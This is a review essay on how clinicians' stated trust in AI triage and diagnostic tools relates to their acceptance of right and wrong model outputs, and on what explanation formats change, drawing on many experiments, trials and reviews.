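The two kinds of triage error also differ in their costs. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (2026) describes undertriage, in which staff underestimate a serious case and may delay care until the patient dies, and overtriage, in which they put a minor case first and waste scarce resources. Suppose that making a seriously ill patient wait does nine times as much harm as sending a well patient ahead. Moving a patient up the queue is then worthwhile whenever

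9 × (probability of serious illness) > 1 × (1 − probability of serious illness)

which is true at any probability above 10%. A nurse who follows this rule will move many patients up unnecessarily, and she will be right to do so.

Calibration is harder to measure when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose accepting a wrong "can wait" output does nine times as much harm as accepting a wrong "urgent" one. A new explanation format leads nurses to reject ten more wrong "urgent" outputs and accept two more wrong "can wait" outputs. They now accept eight fewer wrong outputs in total, but the change prevents 10 units of harm and causes 18. Researchers who study triage therefore need separate acceptance rates for the two kinds of wrong output.

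Few studies of triage models examine clinicians' decisions. Most of those in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 review, measured how well a model predicts. In one exception, staff missed fewer electrocardiograms after a system flagged patients likely to need one within two hours of triage.

Nurses may want explanations for reasons unrelated to calibration. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026) points out that a triage nurse remains responsible for the category she assigns and may have to justify following or overriding the model. The paper proposes that nurses who find a system's reasons clear will have a better attitude towards using it.

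### A simulated shortage of intensive care beds

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) recruited 32 doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of the Medical University of Vienna. The doctors read the paper records of 59 real, critically ill ward patients. They had four hours, or about four minutes per patient. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a model's estimate and then gave a second estimate. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care, knowing that the pandemic had made beds scarce.

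The doctors believed that two independent machine-learning systems were advising them. In fact, both gave the same predefined figure, which came from a formula based on the 4C score, a points system for predicting death from COVID-19. One system showed only the figure, while the other added a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced it most. The researchers mixed real factors with fictional ones and generated the chart's values at random. They also chose at random which system a doctor saw for each patient.

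The doctors' second estimates were a median of 4 percentage points closer to the advice than their first. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Laxar and colleagues had expected the chart to increase the model's influence, and had planned the experiment to detect a difference of 0.2. The doctors kept their first estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to the advice. The weight of advice stayed constant as the hours passed, although the researchers had expected tired doctors to rely more on the model.

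A difference of 4 percentage points in a doctor's survival estimate can change whether a patient is admitted. Doctors had a 5% chance of admitting a patient when they estimated the chance of survival at 30%, a 50% chance at 51%, and a 95% chance at 71%. On that curve, raising the estimate from 51% to 55% corresponds to raising the chance of admission from 50% to about 64%.

The results on trust depend on when the researchers asked. At the end of the session, the doctors rated their trust in the software as a whole at a median of 4 out of 10, and nearly all reported distrusting it in some cases. In February 2023, 8 to 14 months later, Laxar and colleagues asked them to recall how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median of 7 to the system with the chart and 4 to the one without it (p = 0.007).

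The chart could not have helped anyone judge an estimate, because its values were random. Yet doctors remembered trusting the system that showed it much more than the other system, even though it had influenced them no more. After so long, some may have been reconstructing their trust from a general belief that systems that give reasons deserve more trust. The unchanged weight of advice is easier to defend than the higher trust, since a random chart deserved no weight. Laxar and colleagues report that doctors questioned some of the factors on the chart, and suggest that this made them more sceptical of the advice. The researchers did not compare the advice or the doctors' estimates with patient outcomes, so the experiment cannot show whether trust followed accuracy.

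The doctors also answered open-ended written questions before the experiment. Three quarters had made triage decisions before. Their criteria varied and included official checklists, frailty scores and the number of free ventilators. Several said that clinical experience also mattered in ways that were not "necessarily quantifiable". After the experiment, they rated the computer model's influence on their decisions 5.7 out of 10 and that of medical scores in general 3.8, without knowing that the model was itself based on a medical score.

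### Lower trust alongside better diagnoses

Unlike the Vienna experiment, later studies scored clinicians' decisions against a known answer. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 American telehealth providers (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) to judge whether patients had strep throat, a bacterial infection treated with antibiotics. Providers saw each patient's symptoms and a photograph of the throat. A throat culture had already established the answer.

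For the first four patients, providers saw the modified Centor score, a familiar rule that estimates the likelihood of strep from age, fever, cough, swollen glands and the state of the tonsils. For the next four, they saw the output of a mock-up model with one of three kinds of supporting information. The first was the model's performance figures, such as its sensitivity. The second was a set of bars showing how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue had contributed to the output. The third was photographs of similar and contrasting patients. After each case, providers rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

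| | Centor score | Model with performance figures | Model with feature contributions | Model with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Patients with strep identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Patients without strep identified | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| All diagnoses right | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

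When the model came with performance figures or feature contributions, providers trusted it less than the Centor score but made far better diagnoses with it. Gomez and colleagues attribute the lower trust to clinicians' familiarity with the Centor score and its endorsement by prestigious medical bodies. Measuring trust alone would have made the Centor score look like the best of the four aids, but providers made the fewest correct diagnoses with it.

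The improvement in diagnosis is probably smaller than it looks. For patients who had strep, the Centor display gave a likelihood of only 11 to 17%, so a provider could reasonably conclude "probably not strep" and be wrong. This helps explain why accuracy with the score was below the 50% expected from guessing. The model gave a "positive" or "negative" result that was always correct. Providers also always used the Centor score before the model, and on different patients.

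Because the model made no errors, the experiment measured underreliance but not overreliance. Providers rejected between 24% and 37% of the model's outputs. They accepted significantly more with examples than with feature contributions (76% against 63%, p = 0.004), although their stated trust did not differ significantly between the three versions. The experiment cannot show whether providers who saw examples would also have accepted more wrong outputs. No provider saw the model's answer without supporting information, so the explanations may have contributed nothing to the improvement in accuracy.

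Providers could also express doubt by ordering a test. They recommended one for half of the patients without strep when using feature contributions, compared with 30% with the Centor score. These recommendations would have made patients travel for swabs they did not need.

### Responses to wrong outputs

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) recruited ten doctors at the San Matteo hospital in Pavia, Italy, five specializing in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases. Each doctor judged ten COVID-19 patients from the hospital's emergency department, using models from the ALFABETO project that predict whether a patient should be admitted or sent home. The researchers included as many wrong model outputs as right ones.

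The doctors saw three explanations for every patient. The first was a chart of SHAP scores. The second was a small decision tree, built with a method called AraucanaXAI, that approximated the model for similar patients. The third was a Bayesian network, a separate model drawn as a diagram of how the variables depend on one another.

On average, the doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half were wrong. Bergomi and colleagues do not give separate rates for right and wrong predictions. However, ten doctors each judged ten patients, so they agreed in 86 of 100 judgements. Even if they accepted all 50 right predictions, they must also have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. The two acceptance rates therefore differed by at most 28 percentage points.

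Some features of the study probably made the errors hard to spot. Every doctor saw the five correct predictions first, because the researchers did not want early errors to prejudice them against the explanations. By the sixth patient, a doctor had good reason to expect another correct prediction. The wrong predictions also seem to have involved harder, borderline patients. Finally, a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been what the patient needed.

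The doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict their behaviour well. The two who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90% of the predictions, while the three who were familiar with AI agreed with 70 to 80%. With so few doctors, these differences could easily be due to chance.

SHAP received the highest ratings for ease of understanding and for helping with the decision. Infectious disease specialists chose it as the most suitable explanation in 72% of cases, and emergency doctors in 44%. Emergency doctors chose decision trees in 36% of cases, more often than the specialists did. One emergency doctor, who thought aloud during the task, said the trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. This supports the idea of cognitive fit, at least for preference. However, the two doctors who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more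 than 30 on each tree, a large difference for a nurse who has four minutes per patient.

The emergency doctor also spent longer looking at the records of patients the model misclassified, so he may have sensed that something was wrong. But he and his colleague each disagreed with only one of the ten predictions, so each accepted at least four of the five errors. Since all three explanations appeared together, the study cannot show whether any one of them made errors easier to accept.

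*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested two explanation formats for a model that predicts sepsis, using some cases the model got wrong. The static interface listed the most important features and added a written clinical interpretation. The interactive one let clinicians query the model in several ways. Seventeen clinicians, including six physicians and seven nurses or paramedics, judged three patients with each interface. The model was right about two of them. For the other, it either gave a false alarm or missed sepsis.

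The static interface was easier to use than the interactive one. It scored 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, against 71.3 for the interactive one. Clinicians also worked faster with it and reported less mental effort. These results remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The results on reliance are much less certain. Clinicians gave the right answer in 72.5% of cases with the static interface and 74.5% with the interactive one, a difference of one decision out of the 51 made with each. Under both interfaces, clinicians moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, which made them less accurate on the cases it got wrong. The largest loss was 40 percentage points, on false alarms in the interactive interface. As Fredriksdotter and colleagues point out, average accuracy concealed this harm because most of the predictions were correct.

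The researchers also measured "appropriate skepticism" towards the wrong prediction. It was 65% with the static interface and 47% with the interactive one, or 11 and 8 of the 17 clinicians. Those with intensive care experience resisted the wrong prediction equally often with both interfaces (86%). Among the others, the share fell from 50% with the static interface to 20% with the interactive one, which is consistent with five and two clinicians in a group of ten. The static interface's apparent advantage therefore comes from three clinicians, each of whom saw one wrong prediction per interface.

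In this small study, less experienced clinicians resisted fewer errors with the richer, interactive explanations. If a larger study confirmed this, it would complicate a common view, expressed by a senior nurse whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed, that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Clinicians' average confidence also rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they saw the model's output in the interactive interface, with no matching gain in accuracy.

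### An experiment without clinicians

Son (2026), in *In-Silico Sensemaking of Algorithm Aversion in an Emergency Department Digital Twin*, also examined how experience changes the effect of an explanation, but replaced human participants with a language model prompted to play either a novice or an expert in emergency medicine. The simulated clinician received a recommendation to treat a patient as more urgent than the visible signs suggested, because of an injury that a normal examination could miss. The recommendation came with either a causal narrative, which explained how the injury was making the patient deteriorate, or a counterfactual explanation.

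Son ran each combination 30 times, for 120 runs in total. The simulated experts accepted the recommendation in 50% of runs with the causal narrative and 77% with the counterfactual. For the simulated novices, the figures were 87% and 80%. Son suggests that the counterfactual made the experts consider what would happen if they ignored the warning, which interrupted their habit of confirming their first impression.

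This unreviewed preprint provides no evidence about clinicians. Its 120 runs are repeated answers from one language model to one case, so more runs would only measure that model's responses more precisely. Son therefore presents the figures as hypotheses for later studies with people. Those studies would also need to include some unwarranted upgrades, because all of Son's runs used the same recommendation.

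### Nurses and dispatchers in a randomised trial

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a model on real triage decisions at two Swedish ambulance dispatch centres, where nurses answer emergency calls and a dispatcher assigns the ambulances. The trial covered 1,245 situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. In about half, chosen at random, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. The dispatcher could click the mark for more information. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient.

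The researchers judged these choices by the vital signs that ambulance crews recorded on arrival. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of situations with the model and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have done so in 55.7%. The evidence for an improvement is borderline (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers they used to fill in missing data could change whether the result is significant. Dispatchers also decided faster with the model, in a median of 96 seconds instead of 202.

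The coloured marks on the screen for each decision carried useful information about when to trust the model. The patient the model marked was the sickest in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. But dispatchers followed the model almost equally often in both, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time, so they made no detectable use of the colours. They may have been too hurried to consider them, or they may have read red as a sign of the patient's urgency, which is what it usually means in emergency work.

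Dispatchers overrode the model in about 19.1% of situations. Had they always followed it, the share of correct choices would have risen from 68.3% to 72.2%. The 3.9-point difference came entirely from the overridden situations, so in those the model was right about 20 percentage points more often than the dispatcher (3.9 / 19.1). Some overrides may still have been sensible, because a patient can be in danger while her vital signs are normal.

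Better use of the colours would not have solved this problem. Spangler and colleagues estimated that letting the model decide the high-confidence situations and dispatchers the others would have given 71.8%, no better than following the model every time. Because the model was better than the dispatchers on average, more trust would have helped them, even if they had trusted its right and wrong outputs equally. The researchers did not ask dispatchers how much they trusted the model. However, dispatchers more often reran the comparison before sending an ambulance when the first run had withheld the model's choice, which suggests that some were trying again in order to see it.

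Spangler and colleagues also mention an earlier randomised trial in which a model alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The trial found no benefit, which its authors attributed to nurses not following the alerts. Such trials are still rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, classified five studies as dispatch decision support, and only one was a randomised trial.

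### The triage studies compared

| Study | Participants | Formats | Wrong outputs included? | Effect on trust | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laxar and colleagues | 32 doctors | Survival estimate alone, or with a chart of factors | Advice not scored as right or wrong | Recalled months later as 7 out of 10 with the chart and 4 without | Not measured |
| Gomez and colleagues | 121 telehealth providers | Centor score, or a model with performance figures, feature contributions or examples | No | Lower than for the Centor score with performance figures or feature contributions, no clear difference with examples | Not measurable, because every output was right |
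| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 doctors | SHAP, decision tree and Bayesian network, shown together | Yes, 5 of 10 | Not measured | Formats not compared; acceptance of right outputs at most 28 points above acceptance of wrong ones |
| Fredriksdotter and colleagues | 17 clinicians | Static or interactive interface | Yes, 1 of 3 | Confidence rose after the output with the interactive interface | 11 clinicians sceptical of the error with the static interface and 8 with the interactive one, too few to establish a difference |
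| Son | None (120 language-model runs) | Causal narrative or counterfactual | No, the same recommendation every time | No evidence about clinicians | No evidence about clinicians |
| Spangler and colleagues | Dispatchers and nurses at two centres, 1,245 situations | No advice, or a mark coloured by the model's confidence | Yes, about 28% | Not measured | Advice followed about equally often at high and low confidence |

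## Whether stated trust follows model accuracy

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) compared clinicians' trust in right outputs with their trust in wrong ones, which none of the triage studies did. They also recorded whether participants accepted each output.

### An experiment with both ratings and decisions

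Of the 68 participants, 59 said they were registered nurses and nine said they were physicians. Each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients with common complaints, along with a language model's diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers used GPT-4 to draft this material from a 2010 medical textbook and deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation. On the same screen, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants then learned whether the recommendation was right, and won or lost 10 points depending on their decision.

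Stated trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), so on average it followed accuracy from case to case. But participants still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16.5%).

Choudhury and colleagues reasonably warn that lower trust in wrong advice does not necessarily mean users will reject it, but the averages do not show that anyone accepted advice they distrusted. If every participant had given a trust score of 5.5 to each recommendation they accepted and 3.2 to each one they rejected, ratings and decisions would have agreed perfectly. At the experiment's acceptance rates, average trust would then have been 5.12 for right recommendations and 4.35 for wrong ones, which is the same 0.77-point difference the researchers found.

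The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether participants' stated trust matched their behaviour. To do so, they would have to compare each participant's ratings of the wrong advice she accepted with her ratings of the wrong advice she rejected. Their design would also tend to hide a mismatch, because participants gave the ratings just after making their decision, and one of the three questions asked whether they would act on the advice.

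Correctness may also not have caused the difference in trust. Each fictional patient came with only a right recommendation or only a wrong one, so the cases with wrong advice may have been more confusing. Showing each case with right advice to some participants and wrong advice to others would have ruled this out.

### What the acceptance rates mean for patients

The acceptance rates differ by 33.5 percentage points. Psychologists often express such a difference as d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, separately from how readily they say yes:

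d′ = z(acceptance of right outputs) − z(acceptance of wrong outputs) = 0.98 − 0 = 0.98

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means a person cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. If participants with a d′ of 0.98 saw one right and one wrong recommendation side by side, they would find the right one more convincing about 75% of the time.

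The result depends slightly on how Choudhury and colleagues treated missing answers. Half of the participants had 45 seconds for each patient, and together they failed to record a decision in time 50 times. The researchers counted these as rejections, although a nurse who ran out of time may not have decided either way.

| | Missing answers counted as rejections | Missing answers left out |
|---|---|---|
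| Right recommendations accepted | 568 of 680 (83.5%) | 568 of 654 (86.9%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 374 of 748 (50.0%) | 374 of 724 (51.7%) |
| Gap between acceptance rates | 33.5 points | 35.2 points |
| d′ | 0.98 | 1.08 |

Participants seem to have distinguished right advice from wrong less well in their trust ratings than in their decisions. The 0.77-point difference in trust is about 0.42 standard deviations of the ratings, less than half the d′ for decisions. The comparison is rough because the researchers adjusted the trust difference for how hard participants found each case, which may have made it smaller.

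A d′ of about 1 helped participants in this experiment because the model was so often wrong. Accepting every recommendation would have led to the right decision 47.6% of the time, while participants were right 66% of the time. A hospital would be unlikely to buy such a model, so suppose that a model is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and clinicians accept its outputs at the rates in the experiment. They would follow 100 of the 200 wrong outputs and reject about 132 of the 800 right ones. They would get about 768 answers right, fewer than the 800 they would get by accepting every output.

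They could get more answers right by accepting more outputs. With the same d′, they could get at most about 812 right, by accepting about 97% of right outputs and 82% of wrong ones. So with a fairly good model, this much discrimination adds very little to accepting every output.

However, counting right answers treats all errors as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong output does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, accepting everything causes 600 units of harm, while accepting outputs at the rates seen in the experiment causes about 432. Under that assumption, a clinician who rejects half of the wrong outputs may do her patients more good than one who gets more answers right.

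These calculations assume that clinicians would discriminate equally well on a ward, which is doubtful for several reasons. Participants found out after every case whether the model had been right, which clinicians rarely do. Frequent errors may have kept them alert. The researchers recruited them through a paid survey panel and did not verify their credentials. Nurses also do not usually make primary care diagnoses on their own. The experiment did not compare explanations, so it cannot show whether an explanation would have changed the 50%.

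### The model's record or the clinician's own view

Participants could have judged a recommendation by the model's record or by whether they agreed with the advice. The fifth case helps to separate these two explanations. The first four recommendations were right, and participants had learned this after each one. In one of the two series of cases, average trust had risen from 5.04 to 5.38. The fifth recommendation was wrong, and average trust fell to 3.56 before anyone had learned of the error. In the other series, average trust on the fifth case was 3.54. Since the model had a perfect record at that point, participants must have been reacting to the case or the advice itself. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the wrong recommendation.

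An exploratory analysis points in the same direction. The gap in trust between right and wrong advice was 0.70 points wider among participants with more than ten years of experience, and 0.33 points narrower on cases participants found harder. Both results make sense if participants were using their own medical knowledge, but Choudhury and colleagues treat them only as hypotheses because the sample was small for such analyses.

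The effect of the model's record is less clear. Trust fell by about 1.1 points over the 21 cases in one series but did not fall in the other, although the model made 11 errors in each series. Participants who trusted one recommendation tended to trust the next, but this may only mean that some people give higher ratings than others. Despite constant feedback and a score that penalized mistakes, participants accepted 66% of the model's recommendations overall, though fewer than half were correct.

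*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) also found that clinicians trusted a model's diagnosis more when they agreed with it (7.55 on average) than when they disagreed (4.80). In the part of the study that displayed the model's confidence, clinicians could see when it was likely to be wrong, but their trust was almost the same for high-confidence diagnoses (6.95) and low-confidence ones (6.96).

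A clinician who cannot check a model's predictions learns how accurate it is only if someone else collects its record and shows it to her. She can still compare each prediction with her own judgment. In the experiments by Choudhury and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues, that kind of judgment was a fair guide because participants could compare a diagnosis with the patient's symptoms. When the model predicts death within 30 days, her judgment is only another forecast. Suppose she trusts the model only when it agrees with her, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. If her forecasts are right 70% of the time, she will trust 70% of the model's correct predictions and 30% of its wrong ones. If her forecasts are no better than chance, she will trust half of each.

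### Confidence in predictions about the future

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied predictions that participants could not check. Their system, AICare, estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. It charts the risk from visit to visit, ranks the test results that influenced the prediction and adds a written rationale.

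Sixteen clinicians and trainees at Chinese hospitals each assessed ten real patients from old records, five with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record. The researchers knew the patients' outcomes but did not tell participants, and they deliberately included some wrong predictions.

With AICare, participants' average confidence in their own assessments rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale (p = 0.018), and they found the work less demanding. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight participants, all from one kidney department. Those participants' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% (25 to 29 correct answers out of 40), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.619).

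The extra confidence may still have been justified. An improvement of 10 percentage points in accuracy would be a good reason for it, and the study was too small to confirm or exclude one. The results for junior participants are more worrying, although they rest on very few people. The three juniors in the accuracy comparison got 11 of 15 answers right without AICare and 9 with it, while the five seniors improved from 14 of 25 to 20. Across all the hospitals, confidence rose more among juniors (from 3.00 to 3.69) than among seniors (from 3.51 to 3.73).

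Participants rated their trust in AICare once, at the end, averaging 5.18 out of 7. The three obstetric clinicians trusted it least, at 4.42, compared with 5.54 and 5.07 in the two kidney departments. The obstetric model was also less accurate, with an AUC of 0.74 in earlier tests against 0.90 for the kidney model. Three people are too few to establish that this pattern reflects good overall calibration, and they had no outcomes from which to learn that their model was worse.

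Zhu and colleagues reported confidence for all cases together, so nobody can tell whether AICare raised it more when the prediction was right.

The interviews suggest that participants based their trust on checking the model's reasons against the patient's record and their own medical knowledge. One chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison", and Zhu and colleagues conclude that clinicians build trust by verifying the model. But participants could not verify the model's prediction that a patient would die within a year.

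Sometimes this exposed a real fault, as when the same physician objected that the written rationale mentioned digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. In other cases it is hard to say whether the reaction was justified, because the model could have been wrong or could have found a pattern that doctors had missed. Another chief physician distrusted the system because it gave more weight to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, than conventional knowledge would suggest. A colleague was also surprised by the model's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone, but said it "opened up my thinking".

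### Rated usefulness and measured influence

Clinicians may also misjudge how much an explanation affects them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis taken from old hospital records. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the doses suggested by a model called the AI Clinician, or the model's doses with a list of the five patient features that contributed most to the suggestion.

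Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information shifted the dose from what doctors prescribed with the record alone. The model's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 ml per hour with one. The vasopressor dose also shifted by about the same amount with and without an explanation, so adding an explanation had no measurable effect on either dose.

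Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.22, and consultants gave 1.97. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

The study gives good reason for caution but is not conclusive. Each doctor gave one overall rating and saw only a few explained recommendations, since the 12 main cases were divided among four conditions. That makes a modest correlation hard to detect. The researchers measured how closely doctors followed the model by the distance between the prescribed and suggested doses, so a doctor who would have chosen the suggested dose anyway counted as a close follower. Usefulness also differs from trust. And because nobody knows the best doses for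 these patients, the study cannot show whether the doctors should have followed the model.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, the same group (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) had 19 intensive care physicians treat a mannequin in a simulated ward while glasses tracked their gaze. A screen showed safe or unsafe doses with four kinds of explanation. The physicians rated the explanations fairly useful overall, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each kind did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

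The physicians fixed their gaze on the screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704. Almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommended doses, although the study was too small to rule out some increase for the explanations. An experienced doctor can tell from the number that a dose is dangerous, so here too the physicians seem to have reacted based on their own view of the answer.

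### What the reviews found

A larger body of evidence suggests that what clinicians report does help predict what they do. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), the published version of their 2025 review, Jackson, Brown and colleagues found that two factors had the most consistent effects. Clinicians' baseline attitude affected their acceptance of the model's advice in 10 of 11 studies, and incorrect advice worsened their performance in 9 of 10 studies.

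The first finding is evidence against calibration, because a clinician has her baseline attitude before she sees any of the model's outputs. To the extent that this attitude determines what she accepts, her acceptance cannot follow the model's accuracy. Choudhury and colleagues found something similar for stated trust. Each additional point on a five-point scale of intention to use AI was associated with 0.39 more points of trust in every recommendation. A two-point difference in intention was therefore associated with about as much difference in trust as whether the advice was right or wrong.

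In Jackson and colleagues' review, "baseline attitude" includes trust in AI, clinicians' confidence in their own ability and their preference for human advice, which may have different effects. Nagendran and colleagues, for example, found no significant relationship between doctors' attitudes to AI and how closely they followed the suggested doses. None of the studies in the review examined whether baseline attitude affected performance.

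More encouragingly, Jackson and colleagues also note that in four of five studies, experts trusted the model less or found it less helpful than non-experts did. Since experts usually have less to gain from a model, they may be right to trust it less. But this comparison between groups doesn't show how well clinicians judge individual recommendations.

Explanations had no consistent effect on attitudes such as trust. They improved these attitudes in four studies, worsened them in three and made no difference in three. A fall in trust can be a good result, and in two of the studies trust fell when the explanation accompanied wrong advice.

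Earlier reviewers found more positive effects, partly because of what the studies measured. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations raised trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could either raise or lower it in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. One included only two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

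Some of the positive results came from asking clinicians whether explanations increased their trust. In one study, 70% of pathologists agreed that they did. To answer such a question, clinicians have to work out what caused their own attitude, and Nagendran and colleagues' results suggest they may not be good at this. Another study used radiologists' confidence in their readings of knee images as a proxy for trust, and found that confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

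The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that explanations raised trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. The measures included trust scales, technology-acceptance questionnaires and ratings of how plausible the explanations were. A clinician could give high scores on all of these when the model's output was wrong but its explanation seemed sensible.

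Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, give the best evidence of how rarely researchers measure calibration. Of the 140 studies they reviewed, 57 measured trust. Among these, 41 used clinicians' own reports, 17 observed behaviour and only six measured calibration, with some studies using more than one method. The most common finding, in 28 studies, was higher trust or willingness to use the system. Eleven studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the model's competence.

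At least five of those eleven studies did not measure calibration, since only six studies did. Strong and colleagues included studies in this group for results such as better diagnostic accuracy, which can occur even when clinicians get worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Fewer than eleven studies may therefore have shown good calibration. The reviewers warn that increases in reported trust "should not be interpreted as evidence of appropriately calibrated reliance". They also found that researchers had measured trust in too many different ways to determine how far stated trust and reliance diverge, or in which direction.

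### What a trust questionnaire can establish

A hospital that asks its nurses once a year how much they trust a risk score can learn whether trust is rising or falling and whether it is lower on some wards. The hospital would need a rating after every output to learn whether nurses trust right outputs more than wrong ones, and a record of their decisions to learn how many of the score's errors they failed to catch.

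Questionnaires are still useful because decisions alone can also mislead. Suppose nurses accept 95% of a model's recommendations. They may believe the recommendations, or they may accept them because the hospital requires a written reason for every override. The hospital's records would look the same in both cases, so the simplest way to find out is to ask the nurses. If they trust the recommendations too much, they need to know more about the model's errors, but if the paperwork deters them from overriding it, the hospital should change the rule.

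A yes-or-no decision also doesn't show how much a clinician doubted the recommendation. A doctor may accept one recommendation confidently and another with serious misgivings, and only a rating would show which one she would have checked if she'd had time. If clinicians distrust a system so much that they never open it, researchers have no decisions to study.

Questionnaires are also useful for learning what clinicians want. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. Developers can learn from these answers that clinicians will ask for explanations, but not whether explanations would help clinicians use the system well.

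Researchers could make trust ratings easier to compare with accuracy by asking clinicians, after each output, how likely it is to be right, from 0 to 100%. They could then check whether about 70% of the outputs rated at about 70% were right. One nurse interviewed for the acute care study said, "I only trust AI 50%." If she meant that she expects the model to be right half the time, her answer is in the same units as its accuracy, unlike a 4 on a seven-point scale. A probability rating measures a belief about accuracy, which is narrower than trust in Lee and See's sense but can be checked against the model's results.

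Strong et al. and Jackson et al. both recommend collecting clinicians' ratings and decisions, and comparing these with whether the model was right or how well clinicians performed. Of the 45 studies Jackson et al. reviewed, only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

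## How explanations change decisions when the model is wrong

An explanation protects patients from a model's errors only if it helps clinicians reject more of them. To test this, researchers have to show clinicians the same wrong outputs with and without an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

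### Biased models and heat maps

The participants saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients on their own, three with predictions from a normal model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. In an example from Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), the biased model predicted heart failure in overweight people. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

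Without a model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each kind of help.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps | Difference made by heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.3 (from unrounded figures) |

The biased model did much more harm than the normal model did good, and the heat maps changed little in either case. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but their data are less definite. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of heat maps with the biased model runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have slightly increased the harm or undone more than half of it. Even at the top of that range, participants would have done better with no model.

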